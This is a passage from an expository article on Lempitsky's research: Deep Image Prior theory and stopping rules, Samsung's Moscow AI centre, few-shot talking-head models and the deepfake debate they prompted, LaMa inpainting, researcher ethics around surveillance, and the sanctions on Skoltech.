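Ulyanov and colleagues also used the prior to study what information a trained network keeps and discards. If $\Phi$ is the first few layers of a classifier and $x_0$ is a photograph, the later layers produce the same output for any other image with the same features $\Phi(x_0)$. Any difference between the two images is therefore information that the first layers have lost. Minimising $\|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x_0)\|^2$ can find such images, but an unrestricted search often finds meaningless patterns that happen to produce the right features. Restricting the search to natural-looking images gives what Aravindh Mahendran and Vedaldi had called the natural pre-image.

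The choice of restriction affects the recovered image. Total variation is such a weak restriction that images recovered from the deep layers of AlexNet, a well-known classifier, remain noisy. A second network trained to turn features back into images gives cleaner results, but it may add details from its training photographs, which a viewer could mistake for information preserved in the classifier's features. Deep Image Prior has no training photographs to draw details from, and its images from the deep layers were often still recognisable. It does have biases, for instance towards repeated texture, and the evidence consists of pictures judged by eye.

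### Competing explanations

The fitting-speed experiment shows that the network fits photographs faster than noise but not why. One explanation is a preference for low frequencies, that is, for broad areas of light and dark over fine detail. Alkhouri, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Untrained Deep Models for Inverse Problems*, set out the mathematics. If the network is very wide, its weights barely move during fitting, and its output changes almost linearly with them. One can then split the image into patterns that the network fits independently. After $t$ steps of size $\eta$, the fitted share of pattern $i$ is

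$$1 - (1 - \eta \kappa_i)^t,$$

where $\kappa_i$ depends on the architecture and is large for broad patterns and small for fine ones. Suppose $\eta\kappa$ is 0.1 for a broad pattern and 0.001 for a fine one. After 30 steps the network has fitted 96% of the broad pattern and 3% of the fine one. After 3,000 steps it has fitted 95% of the fine one too. Photographs consist mostly of broad patterns, while white noise is spread evenly over all of them, so the early output is mostly photograph.

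This account predicts that stopping early loses fine texture along with the noise, and that the method can't remove smooth damage, such as a gradual change in brightness. In a test on a one-dimensional signal, Alkhouri and colleagues found that a real network closely followed the formula. But the derivation assumes plain gradient descent, and most people use Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Arridge, Denker and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Image Prior for Computed Tomography Reconstruction*, note that the linear approximation no longer holds with Adam.

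In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior*, Cheng, Gadelha and colleagues (2019) proved that, before any fitting, the output of a random network approaches a Gaussian process as the number of channels grows. A Gaussian process here is a random image fully described by how strongly pixels at each distance resemble each other. If this description is right, replacing the network with the corresponding Gaussian process should give the same restorations. On a 64-by-64 inpainting task, the network's PSNR approached that of the Gaussian process as they added channels. The replacement is impractical for large images, because a 500-by-500 image would need 233 GB of memory. Whether the match holds for deeper networks remained open.

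Their view also suggests that overfitting comes from looking for a single best set of weights instead of averaging over all plausible ones. Cheng and colleagues approximated that average by adding random noise to every update and averaging the later outputs. The score then stayed stable however long they ran the method. On the nine noisy photographs it reached 30.81 dB, against 30.33 for the best ordinary variant, which they had stopped at the ideal moment by consulting the clean images. It took 20,000 steps instead of at most 1,800, and it still scored below CBM3D, which they list at 31.68.

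Heckel and Hand (2018), in *Deep Decoder*, limited how much noise the network could fit by giving it few weights. It has about 100,000 weights for an image of 786,432 numbers, so it can't copy most of the noise however long the fitting lasts. In their experiments it still could not fit pure noise after 50,000 steps, while Deep Image Prior could. They also proved a bound on how much noise a one-layer version can fit, but at the network's usual size the bound is too loose to guarantee anything, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

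A network with too few weights to reproduce noise should also have too few to reproduce fine texture, and the scores are consistent with this. The Deep Decoder beat Deep Image Prior at denoising on eight of ten images and lost on the zebra and the baboon, which are full of stripes and fur. It averaged 27.0 dB to Deep Image Prior's 25.1, but that gap is probably too large. On the F16 aeroplane picture, the Deep Decoder scored 29.1 dB. Heckel and Hand report 25.0 dB for Deep Image Prior on that picture, while Cheng and colleagues got 29.8 from its plain version with nearly the same amount of noise and ideal stopping.

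The Deep Decoder has no convolutions in the usual sense, because its weights only mix channels within a single pixel. Neighbouring pixels influence each other only through upsampling, the fixed step that enlarges the image from layer to layer. Without that step, the network would fit scrambled pixels as easily as a photograph. Cheng and colleagues' formulas also show that upsampling creates resemblance between distant pixels, even when the input is pure noise. Convolution may therefore deserve less credit than the original paper gave it.

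### Deciding when to stop

The best moment to stop varies even between similar images. Alkhouri and colleagues denoised four photographs of cats with the same random starting weights and settings, and the quality of each peaked at a different step. Overfitting can come from missing measurements as well as from noise. When an MRI scanner takes only a quarter of the usual measurements to save time, many images fit them equally well, and the network can drift towards a wrong one. In one knee scan, the best image came at step 240, and false patterns had appeared by step 5,000.

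In 2021, Wang and colleagues proposed a widely used stopping rule that tracks how much the output varies over a window of recent steps. The variation shrinks as the picture settles and grows again as noise enters, so the rule stops when the variation is lowest. In *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the rule often stops too soon on detailed images. On Urban100, a set of pictures of buildings, it stopped about 3 dB below the best point.

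Their alternative starts from an ideal case with two photographs of the same scene, each with its own noise. One fits the network to the first and compares its output $\hat{x}_t$ with the second, $y_2$. Averaged over the noise in $y_2$, which has variance $\sigma^2$, the result for $n$ pixels is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{n}\|\hat{x}_t - y_2\|^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{n}\|\hat{x}_t - x\|^2 + \sigma^2.$$

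The first term on the right is the true error and the second is constant, so the comparison is lowest exactly when the restoration is best. In place of a second photograph, Huang and colleagues compare one colour channel of the output with a different channel of the noisy image, or hide about 2% of the pixels from the fitting and check the output against those. On Urban100, their two rules for colour images stopped the fitting within 0.2 to 0.3 dB of the best point. This works as long as the damage differs between the two things compared. JPEG blocks tend to appear in all colour channels, so the colour comparison would probably fail on the original paper's JPEG example.

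Other remedies change the fitting itself. Arridge and colleagues tested several on an X-ray scan of a walnut, using 7,680 measurements to reconstruct an image of 251,001 pixels. The table gives PSNR in decibels.

| Method | Best point | Where Wang's rule stops | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Image Prior | 28.58 | 26.10 | 17.55 |
| With total variation added | 28.40 | 27.52 | 26.32 |
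| Self-guided | 28.83 | 26.11 | 28.82 |
| Autoencoding sequential | 28.71 | 28.15 | 18.66 |
| With a trained denoiser | 30.98 | 30.97 | 30.97 |

The self-guided and autoencoding methods update the input $z$ along with the weights and keep the output close to $z$. Total variation without a network scored 26.88. The original method beats this at its best point, but not at the point where the stopping rule ends the run. All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Arridge and colleagues chose the settings by comparing results with the true image. Results also vary by task. Alkhouri and colleagues, some of whom developed the autoencoding method, found it among the most resistant to overfitting in denoising, but it lost 10 dB on the walnut.

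The largest gain came from a denoiser trained on other images, so training supplies some of what the untrained network lacks. Training also helps with speed. When Arridge and colleagues trained the network on simulated scans of ellipses before fitting it, fitting began at about 24 dB instead of 6, although the best score was 0.6 dB lower. They recommend this only when the simulated scans closely resemble the real ones, so distribution shift becomes a problem again. *On Measuring and Controlling the Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior* (2022) describes another difficulty, which is that it was unclear how to adjust the prior except by changing the architecture.

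### Use in 2025 and 2026, and diffusion models

Untrained networks remain most useful where clean examples are scarce, above all in medical and scientific imaging. *Revolutionizing Diffusion MRI Microstructure Mapping via Global Inversion* (2026) uses them to map the fine structure of tissue from scans that track the movement of water. The stated reasons are that the networks need no training data, favour simple solutions, and have so many weights that a good overall fit is easier to find. Arridge and colleagues list positron emission tomography and electrical impedance tomography among other uses, and consider three-dimensional scans especially suitable because few collections of them exist to train on.

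Deep Image Prior's main trained competitors are now diffusion models, which learn from many images how to turn noise into a picture in small steps and can be steered to match a measurement. Alkhouri and colleagues compared them with newer variants of Deep Image Prior on MRI, X-ray tomography, inpainting and deblurring. The untrained variants did as well or better, with the widest lead on the medical scans. But the comparison shows example images, some of the variants are the researchers' own, and the diffusion methods date from around 2022. The results show that an untrained network can compete on some scans, but not that it generally wins. Deep Image Prior's slowness matters less here than against ordinary trained networks, because diffusion models also need many steps per image.

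Much recent work combines the two approaches. *Net2Net* (2025) pairs an untrained network with a pre-trained one to remove real camera noise. *Sequential Diffusion-Guided Deep Image Prior For Medical Image Reconstruction* (2024) uses a diffusion model to clean up the network's input between rounds of fitting, and reports better MRI and tomography images than either the original method or leading diffusion methods alone. Hyungjin Chung and Jong Chul Ye instead fit the weights of a diffusion model to a single scan so that it can handle images unlike those in its training data.

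## The Samsung AI Center in Moscow, from 2018

Samsung opened its AI centre in Moscow, SAIC-Moscow, on 29 May 2018. Lempitsky had been working for both Skoltech and Samsung for about two years when the journal version of Deep Image Prior appeared in 2020. His group at Samsung worked mainly on images of people that could be animated. Its best-known result animated the Mona Lisa and drew the group into an argument about deepfakes, realistic fake videos of real people.

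### What Samsung wanted, and whom it hired

Samsung (2018) announced the centre on 22 May, along with new centres in Cambridge and Toronto. The company wanted about 1,000 advanced AI researchers worldwide by 2020 and expected the Moscow centre to draw on Russia's strength in mathematics and physics. According to Samsung's release for the opening, the centre would work on computer vision and on basic algorithms for an AI platform, for applications including robotics and driver assistance. Jin Wook Lee, who headed Samsung's research institute in Russia, said the company planned to put AI into all its products and services by 2020.

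Dmitry Vetrov, a professor at the Higher School of Economics (HSE) in Moscow, became head of the machine learning laboratory. According to HSE University's *HSE Professor to Head Up Machine Learning Research at Samsung Centre*, his job included developing new probabilistic models of neural networks and overseeing their use in Samsung's development tools.

Lempitsky's title changed between 2018 and 2020. The announcement of 22 May names him and Vetrov as leaders of the centre's research on AI algorithms. The opening release describes him as leader of a research group for computer vision, learning and telepresence (technology that lets people far apart feel they are in the same room). He still had that post in November 2018, when, according to Samsung (2018), his group gave a talk called "Drawing humans with Neural Networks" at the centre's first forum. By early 2020 he was director of the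 centre, according to prog.world's *Samsung Moscow Center for Artificial Intelligence in employee stories*.

Samsung had joint laboratories with Moscow State University, HSE and the St Petersburg branch of the Steklov mathematical institute, but its 2018 lists of them do not include Skoltech. Samsung's centre was connected to Skoltech through Lempitsky and his students. According to Skoltech's profile of one student, Taras Khakhulin, the centre sponsored and hosted most of his doctoral research. Some of the papers Skoltech lists for the computer vision group give both institutions as affiliations, so the credit cannot be divided cleanly between them.

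Work on domain adaptation also continued at the centre, in a different laboratory. Danila Rukhovich and Danil Galeev, who worked under Anton Konushin, presented a prize-winning entry for both tracks of a 2019 adaptation competition. Rukhovich gave the example of a self-driving car that learns from cheap computer-generated images of streets and unlabelled pictures of real ones. Ganin and Lempitsky had worked on the same problem with synthetic house numbers.

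### Talking heads from a few photographs

A talking-head model generates video of a particular person's head, controlled by a sequence of facial landmarks, which are points marking the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. In 2019 the most realistic systems needed several minutes of video or a large set of photographs of the person, and hours of training for each new head. Systems that shift the pixels of an existing picture, as the group's own *DeepWarp* did with eyes, could work from a single photograph but failed when the head turned far. *Few-Shot Adversarial Learning of Realistic Neural Talking Head Models* (Zakharov, Shysheya and colleagues, 2019) introduced a model that generates every frame from scratch but needs only a few photographs of the person, because it is first trained on videos of many other people.

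The system has three networks:

- The embedder $E$ takes a video frame $x$ and an image $y$ of its landmarks, drawn as coloured lines. It outputs 512 numbers, the embedding, which should describe the person whatever the pose.
- The generator $G$ takes a landmark image and an embedding and draws the frame. Most of its weights are the same for everyone. The rest are specific to the person, and the system computes them from the embedding.
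- The discriminator $D$ takes a frame, its landmarks and the number of the video, and scores how real the frame looks.

The person-specific weights rescale the generator's features in its instance normalisation layers. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky had introduced this type of layer in 2016 to turn photographs into paintings.

At each training step the program picks a video and takes nine frames from it. It averages the embeddings of eight frames and asks the generator for the ninth, giving it only the landmarks:

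$$\hat{e} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8} E(x_{s_k}, y_{s_k}), \qquad \hat{x}_t = G(y_t, \hat{e}).$$

The generator never receives the ninth frame, so it can't succeed by copying and has to learn how a face seen in some poses will look in another. The loss compares features of the generated and real frames, using one network trained to recognise objects and another trained to recognise faces. It also rewards a high score from the discriminator.

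The discriminator's score for video $i$ is

$$D = V(x, y)^{\top}(W_i + w_0) + b,$$

where $V$ is a convolutional network that outputs 512 numbers. The vector $w_0$ is common to all videos and covers general realism and whether the face fits the landmarks. $W_i$ belongs to one video and so covers whether the face looks like that person. Training pushes the scores of real frames above 1 and those of generated frames below −1. If a real frame scores 0.4 and a generated one −0.2, the discriminator's losses are 0.6 and 0.8, and each loss reaches zero once the score is past its mark.

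A new person has no $W_i$, so the discriminator would have no vector for scoring the likeness. Zakharov and colleagues solved this by adding a loss term that pulls each $W_i$ towards the embedder's output for the same video. The new person's embedding can then replace the missing vector.

Once trained, the system needs only about 0.06 seconds of preparation to draw a new person. The pictures look realistic but often not quite like the person, so a second stage, fine-tuning, continues the adversarial training on the few available photographs. On one graphics processor, this took 44 seconds for a single photograph and about four and a half minutes for 32. When Zakharov and colleagues started with random person-specific values instead of computed ones, fine-tuning never produced a plausible image. Deep Image Prior works with random starting weights, but a network has to learn about faces before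 it can fill in the far side of one.

### How convincing the heads were

Zakharov and colleagues used two collections of videos of people speaking, VoxCeleb1 and VoxCeleb2. VoxCeleb2 has about ten times as many videos as VoxCeleb1. They tested on 50 videos of people who were not in the training data, holding back 32 frames from each. For comparison, they ran X2Face, which shifts pixels, and Pix2pixHD, which generates frames directly.

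In the user study, people saw three pictures of the same person from three different videos and had to find the fake one. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The comparison of the three systems used 4,800 such triplets, each shown to five people. The table gives the share of correct answers, so a lower share is better.

| Frames of the new person | X2Face | Pix2pixHD | New system, VoxCeleb1 | New system, VoxCeleb2, no fine-tuning | New system, VoxCeleb2, fine-tuned |
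|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 82% | 62% | 43% | 46% |
| 8 | 83% | 79% | 62% | 40% | 39% |
| 32 | 85% | 71% | 61% | 38% | 33% |

On VoxCeleb1, people spotted the new system's fakes about as often whether it used one photograph or 32. Switching to the larger dataset made a big difference, but the test videos also changed, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable. Fine-tuning on a single photograph made the fakes slightly easier to spot, and it helped only when there were many photographs.

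The new system did much less well on automatic measures than in the user study. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. With 32 frames on VoxCeleb1, Pix2pixHD scored 24.0 and the new system 29.5. X2Face was slightly ahead on structural similarity, which measures how closely a frame matches the true one. Zakharov and colleagues argued that the rivals' training objectives favour these scores and that the scores agree poorly with human judgement. That is plausible, since viewers identified X2Face's fakes most often, but it leaves the user study as the main evidence for the system.

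The 33% in the last column is a perfect score, but only for still pictures 224 pixels high. Nobody in the study watched a video, where unnatural movement might reveal a fake. The landmarks also came from the same video as the person's photographs. Zakharov and colleagues acknowledge that using someone else's landmarks causes a noticeable mismatch of personality, and for the animated portraits they searched for driving videos of people with faces similar in shape to the one in the picture. The landmarks also carry no information about gaze, which is odd given the group's years of work on redirecting eyes in images.

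Later work tried to fix these weaknesses. In 2020, the group's *Neural Head Reenactment with Latent Pose Descriptors* replaced the landmarks with a learned description of the pose. MegaPortraits, a later system from Samsung Labs, produces sharper heads from one picture and, according to The Decoder, depends less on the driver and the avatar looking alike.

### The argument about deepfakes

The paper came out in May 2019, and the Mona Lisa got most of the attention. The BBC, quoted in Price (2019), called the work the latest version of deepfake technology and reported that some people were worried about it. Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated media at Dartmouth College, told reporters the work was another step towards fakes indistinguishable from the real thing. TechSpot linked his warning to misinformation, fraud and election tampering.

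Others thought the danger was some way off. Smithsonian Magazine pointed out that Samsung's system was expensive and required expertise, and that cruder methods already worked. A video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi, slowed down to make her sound drunk, had circulated a week earlier. Tim Hwang told *Wired* that once fakes become undetectable, people will have to rely on fact-checking and context.

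The point about Pelosi is good, but the point about cost is weaker, because cost protects people only while the trained networks stay private. Nearly all the expense is in the first stage of training, which has to be paid for only once. Anyone who then gets hold of the networks needs just a photograph and less than a minute on a graphics processor.

Zakharov and colleagues had presented the system as a tool for video calls, multiplayer games and special effects. They treated faking as a technical matter. They wrote that convincing videos of one person driven by another person's movements would require a way to adapt the facial landmarks, and that many applications only require people to animate their own heads. This is true of video calls, but it does not protect someone whose photograph is on the internet, because the system cannot check who is supplying the photograph.

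### LaMa

The inpainting model LaMa, also from the Samsung years, has attracted much less controversy and is still in use. Suvorov, Logacheva and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Resolution-robust Large Mask Inpainting with Fourier Convolutions* to address a limitation of ordinary convolutions. A 3-by-3 filter uses only neighbouring pixels, and in the middle of a large hole all of those are missing, so information from the edge has to pass through many layers to get there.

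LaMa applies a Fourier transform to some of its features, which rewrites them as a sum of waves that each cover the whole image. The network adjusts the waves and converts them back. Changing one wave changes every pixel, so even the first layers can use the entire image. The method suits fences, bricks and rows of windows because a regular pattern consists of a few strong waves.

The training also differs from earlier practice. Suvorov and colleagues cut unusually large holes in the training pictures and found that this generally improved results on small holes as well. To judge the output, they used a second network, which also takes in a wide area, and compared the features it computed for the output and the original picture. Comparing pixels would favor blurry output, since a blur is the average of the plausible fillings.

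When filling wide holes in photographs of places, LaMa had an FID of 2.21 with 27 million weights. The same design with ordinary convolutions had 3.51 with 46 million. A version with dilated convolutions, whose filters have gaps between their points to cover a wider area, reached 2.30, also with 46 million. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from covering a wider area, which the Fourier transform does with fewer weights. CoModGAN did better than LaMa on the wide holes, scoring 1.82, but had four times as many weights.

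Suvorov and colleagues trained LaMa on images 256 pixels wide, but it also works on images around 2,000 pixels wide, without any adaptation to the distribution shift. They credit the structure of the Fourier layers for this. Deep Image Prior had shown how much a convolutional structure can do with no training data, and LaMa shows that the choice of structure still matters after a million training steps.

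The code page for *LaMa*, by Suvorov, Logacheva and colleagues, lists about a dozen apps and tools that other people have built with it, mostly for removing unwanted objects from photographs. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) uses LaMa to explain the decisions of image classifiers, by replacing parts of a picture and recording how the decision changes. Each explanation takes about 1,000 altered pictures. Newer diffusion and transformer models produce better-looking replacements but are too slow to make that many.

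### Lempitsky and Redmon on responsibility

Lempitsky discussed the ethics of computer vision in the interview with Synthesis AI. He finalised it on 22 February 2022, two days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and it came out about half a year later. The interviewer, Sergey Nikolenko, had run a laboratory at SAIC-Moscow and written a paper with him, so the conversation was friendly, but Nikolenko did ask him about Joseph Redmon.

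Redmon created YOLO, a widely used program for finding objects in images. He left computer vision research in early 2020. He said he loved the work but could no longer ignore its military uses and the threat to privacy.

Lempitsky's own surveillance-related work was the abandoned re-identification project of 2016. He joked that reviewers agreed it had not advanced the field much. He declined to judge the "good and well-meaning people" he knew who still worked on face recognition. He expected the technology to help strong democracies and harm people under authoritarian rule, and said the harm was already starting in Russia.

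He expected the same split from AI and automation generally, with a strongly positive effect overall and dystopias in some places. He thought even many resignations like Redmon's would not stop progress, so he looked to political institutions, which need strengthening more urgently the faster the technology moves. He said researchers can and must tell the public what the technology does now and will probably do next. He knew this sounded like passing the responsibility to politicians and civil society, but said he was being realistic.

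Whether one agrees with Lempitsky depends largely on the purpose of refusing. He is probably right that a few resignations won't stop a technology, but Redmon's stated reason was that he did not want to contribute. Lempitsky seems to share this concern, since he sleeps better knowing that his own surveillance work had no impact. That would be little comfort if all that mattered was whether somebody else would have done the work anyway.

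His remedy also has a gap, because a democracy's institutions can regulate a published method only within its own borders. A government that nobody can restrain can use the same method, and stronger institutions are hardest to build in the countries where he thought surveillance would do the most harm.

Avoiding projects explicitly described as surveillance may not achieve much either. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) set out to trace the path from computer vision research to surveillance, which they thought had remained obscure. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) reports a study which found that computer vision research almost always involves analysing people and their surroundings, and that most of the resulting patents can be used for surveillance. That is a loose standard, and a patent doesn't show that the technology is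 in use. Still, the finding suggests that a researcher who wanted to stay clear of surveillance might have to leave the field, as Redmon did.

### 2022 and after

Lempitsky left Samsung before the war. The LaMa paper of September 2021 lists his affiliations as Samsung and Skoltech, but by February 2022 he was leading a virtual reality project at Yandex and still headed the Skoltech group. By the time the interview appeared that summer, he had left both Yandex and Skoltech and was working on a startup in augmented and virtual reality. Nikolenko's foreword makes clear that the war began between the interview and its publication, but it does not give Lempitsky's reasons for leaving.

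On 25 February, the day after the invasion, Skoltech's founding partner, MIT, notified it that MIT was using its right to end their joint programme (MIT, 2022). MIT's president, Rafael Reif, had decided that the relationship could not continue. In its *Statement concerning annulment of cooperation with MIT* (2022), Skoltech expressed regret and credited MIT with much of what it had become over ten years.

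American sanctions on Skoltech followed on 2 August. The US Department of State's *Imposing Additional Costs on Russia for Its Continued War Against Ukraine* (2022) states that Skoltech was sanctioned for operating in Russia's technology sector. It adds that Skoltech had close ties to the defence industry for nearly a decade. According to the document, makers of tanks, missiles and combat aircraft had contributed to its endowment, and it had worked with defence companies on materials for tanks and aircraft wings and on engines for ships. The sanctions freeze any property Skoltech has in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with the institute without a licence.

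Skoltech's president replied the next day in the *President's address* (2022). He denied that the university did secret research for the military and said the West wanted to exhaust Russia's intellectual potential. His denial does not address the State Department's account, which is based on donations and industrial partnerships rather than secret research. That account does not mention computer vision. Skoltech was still under sanctions in September 2026, according to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search*, the US Treasury's register.

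The State Department's August 2022 list does not include Samsung's centre. Samsung reportedly kept some research running in Moscow afterwards, and in September 2026 it was reportedly looking for a large office in the city. It remains unconfirmed whether SAIC-Moscow still exists under that name, who leads it, or whether any of Lempitsky's former group work there.

The Skoltech group's list of selected papers ends in 2021. Lempitsky's page at the University of Edinburgh, dated October 2024, lists him as an honorary fellow of its School of Informatics. The startup's later history is also unconfirmed.
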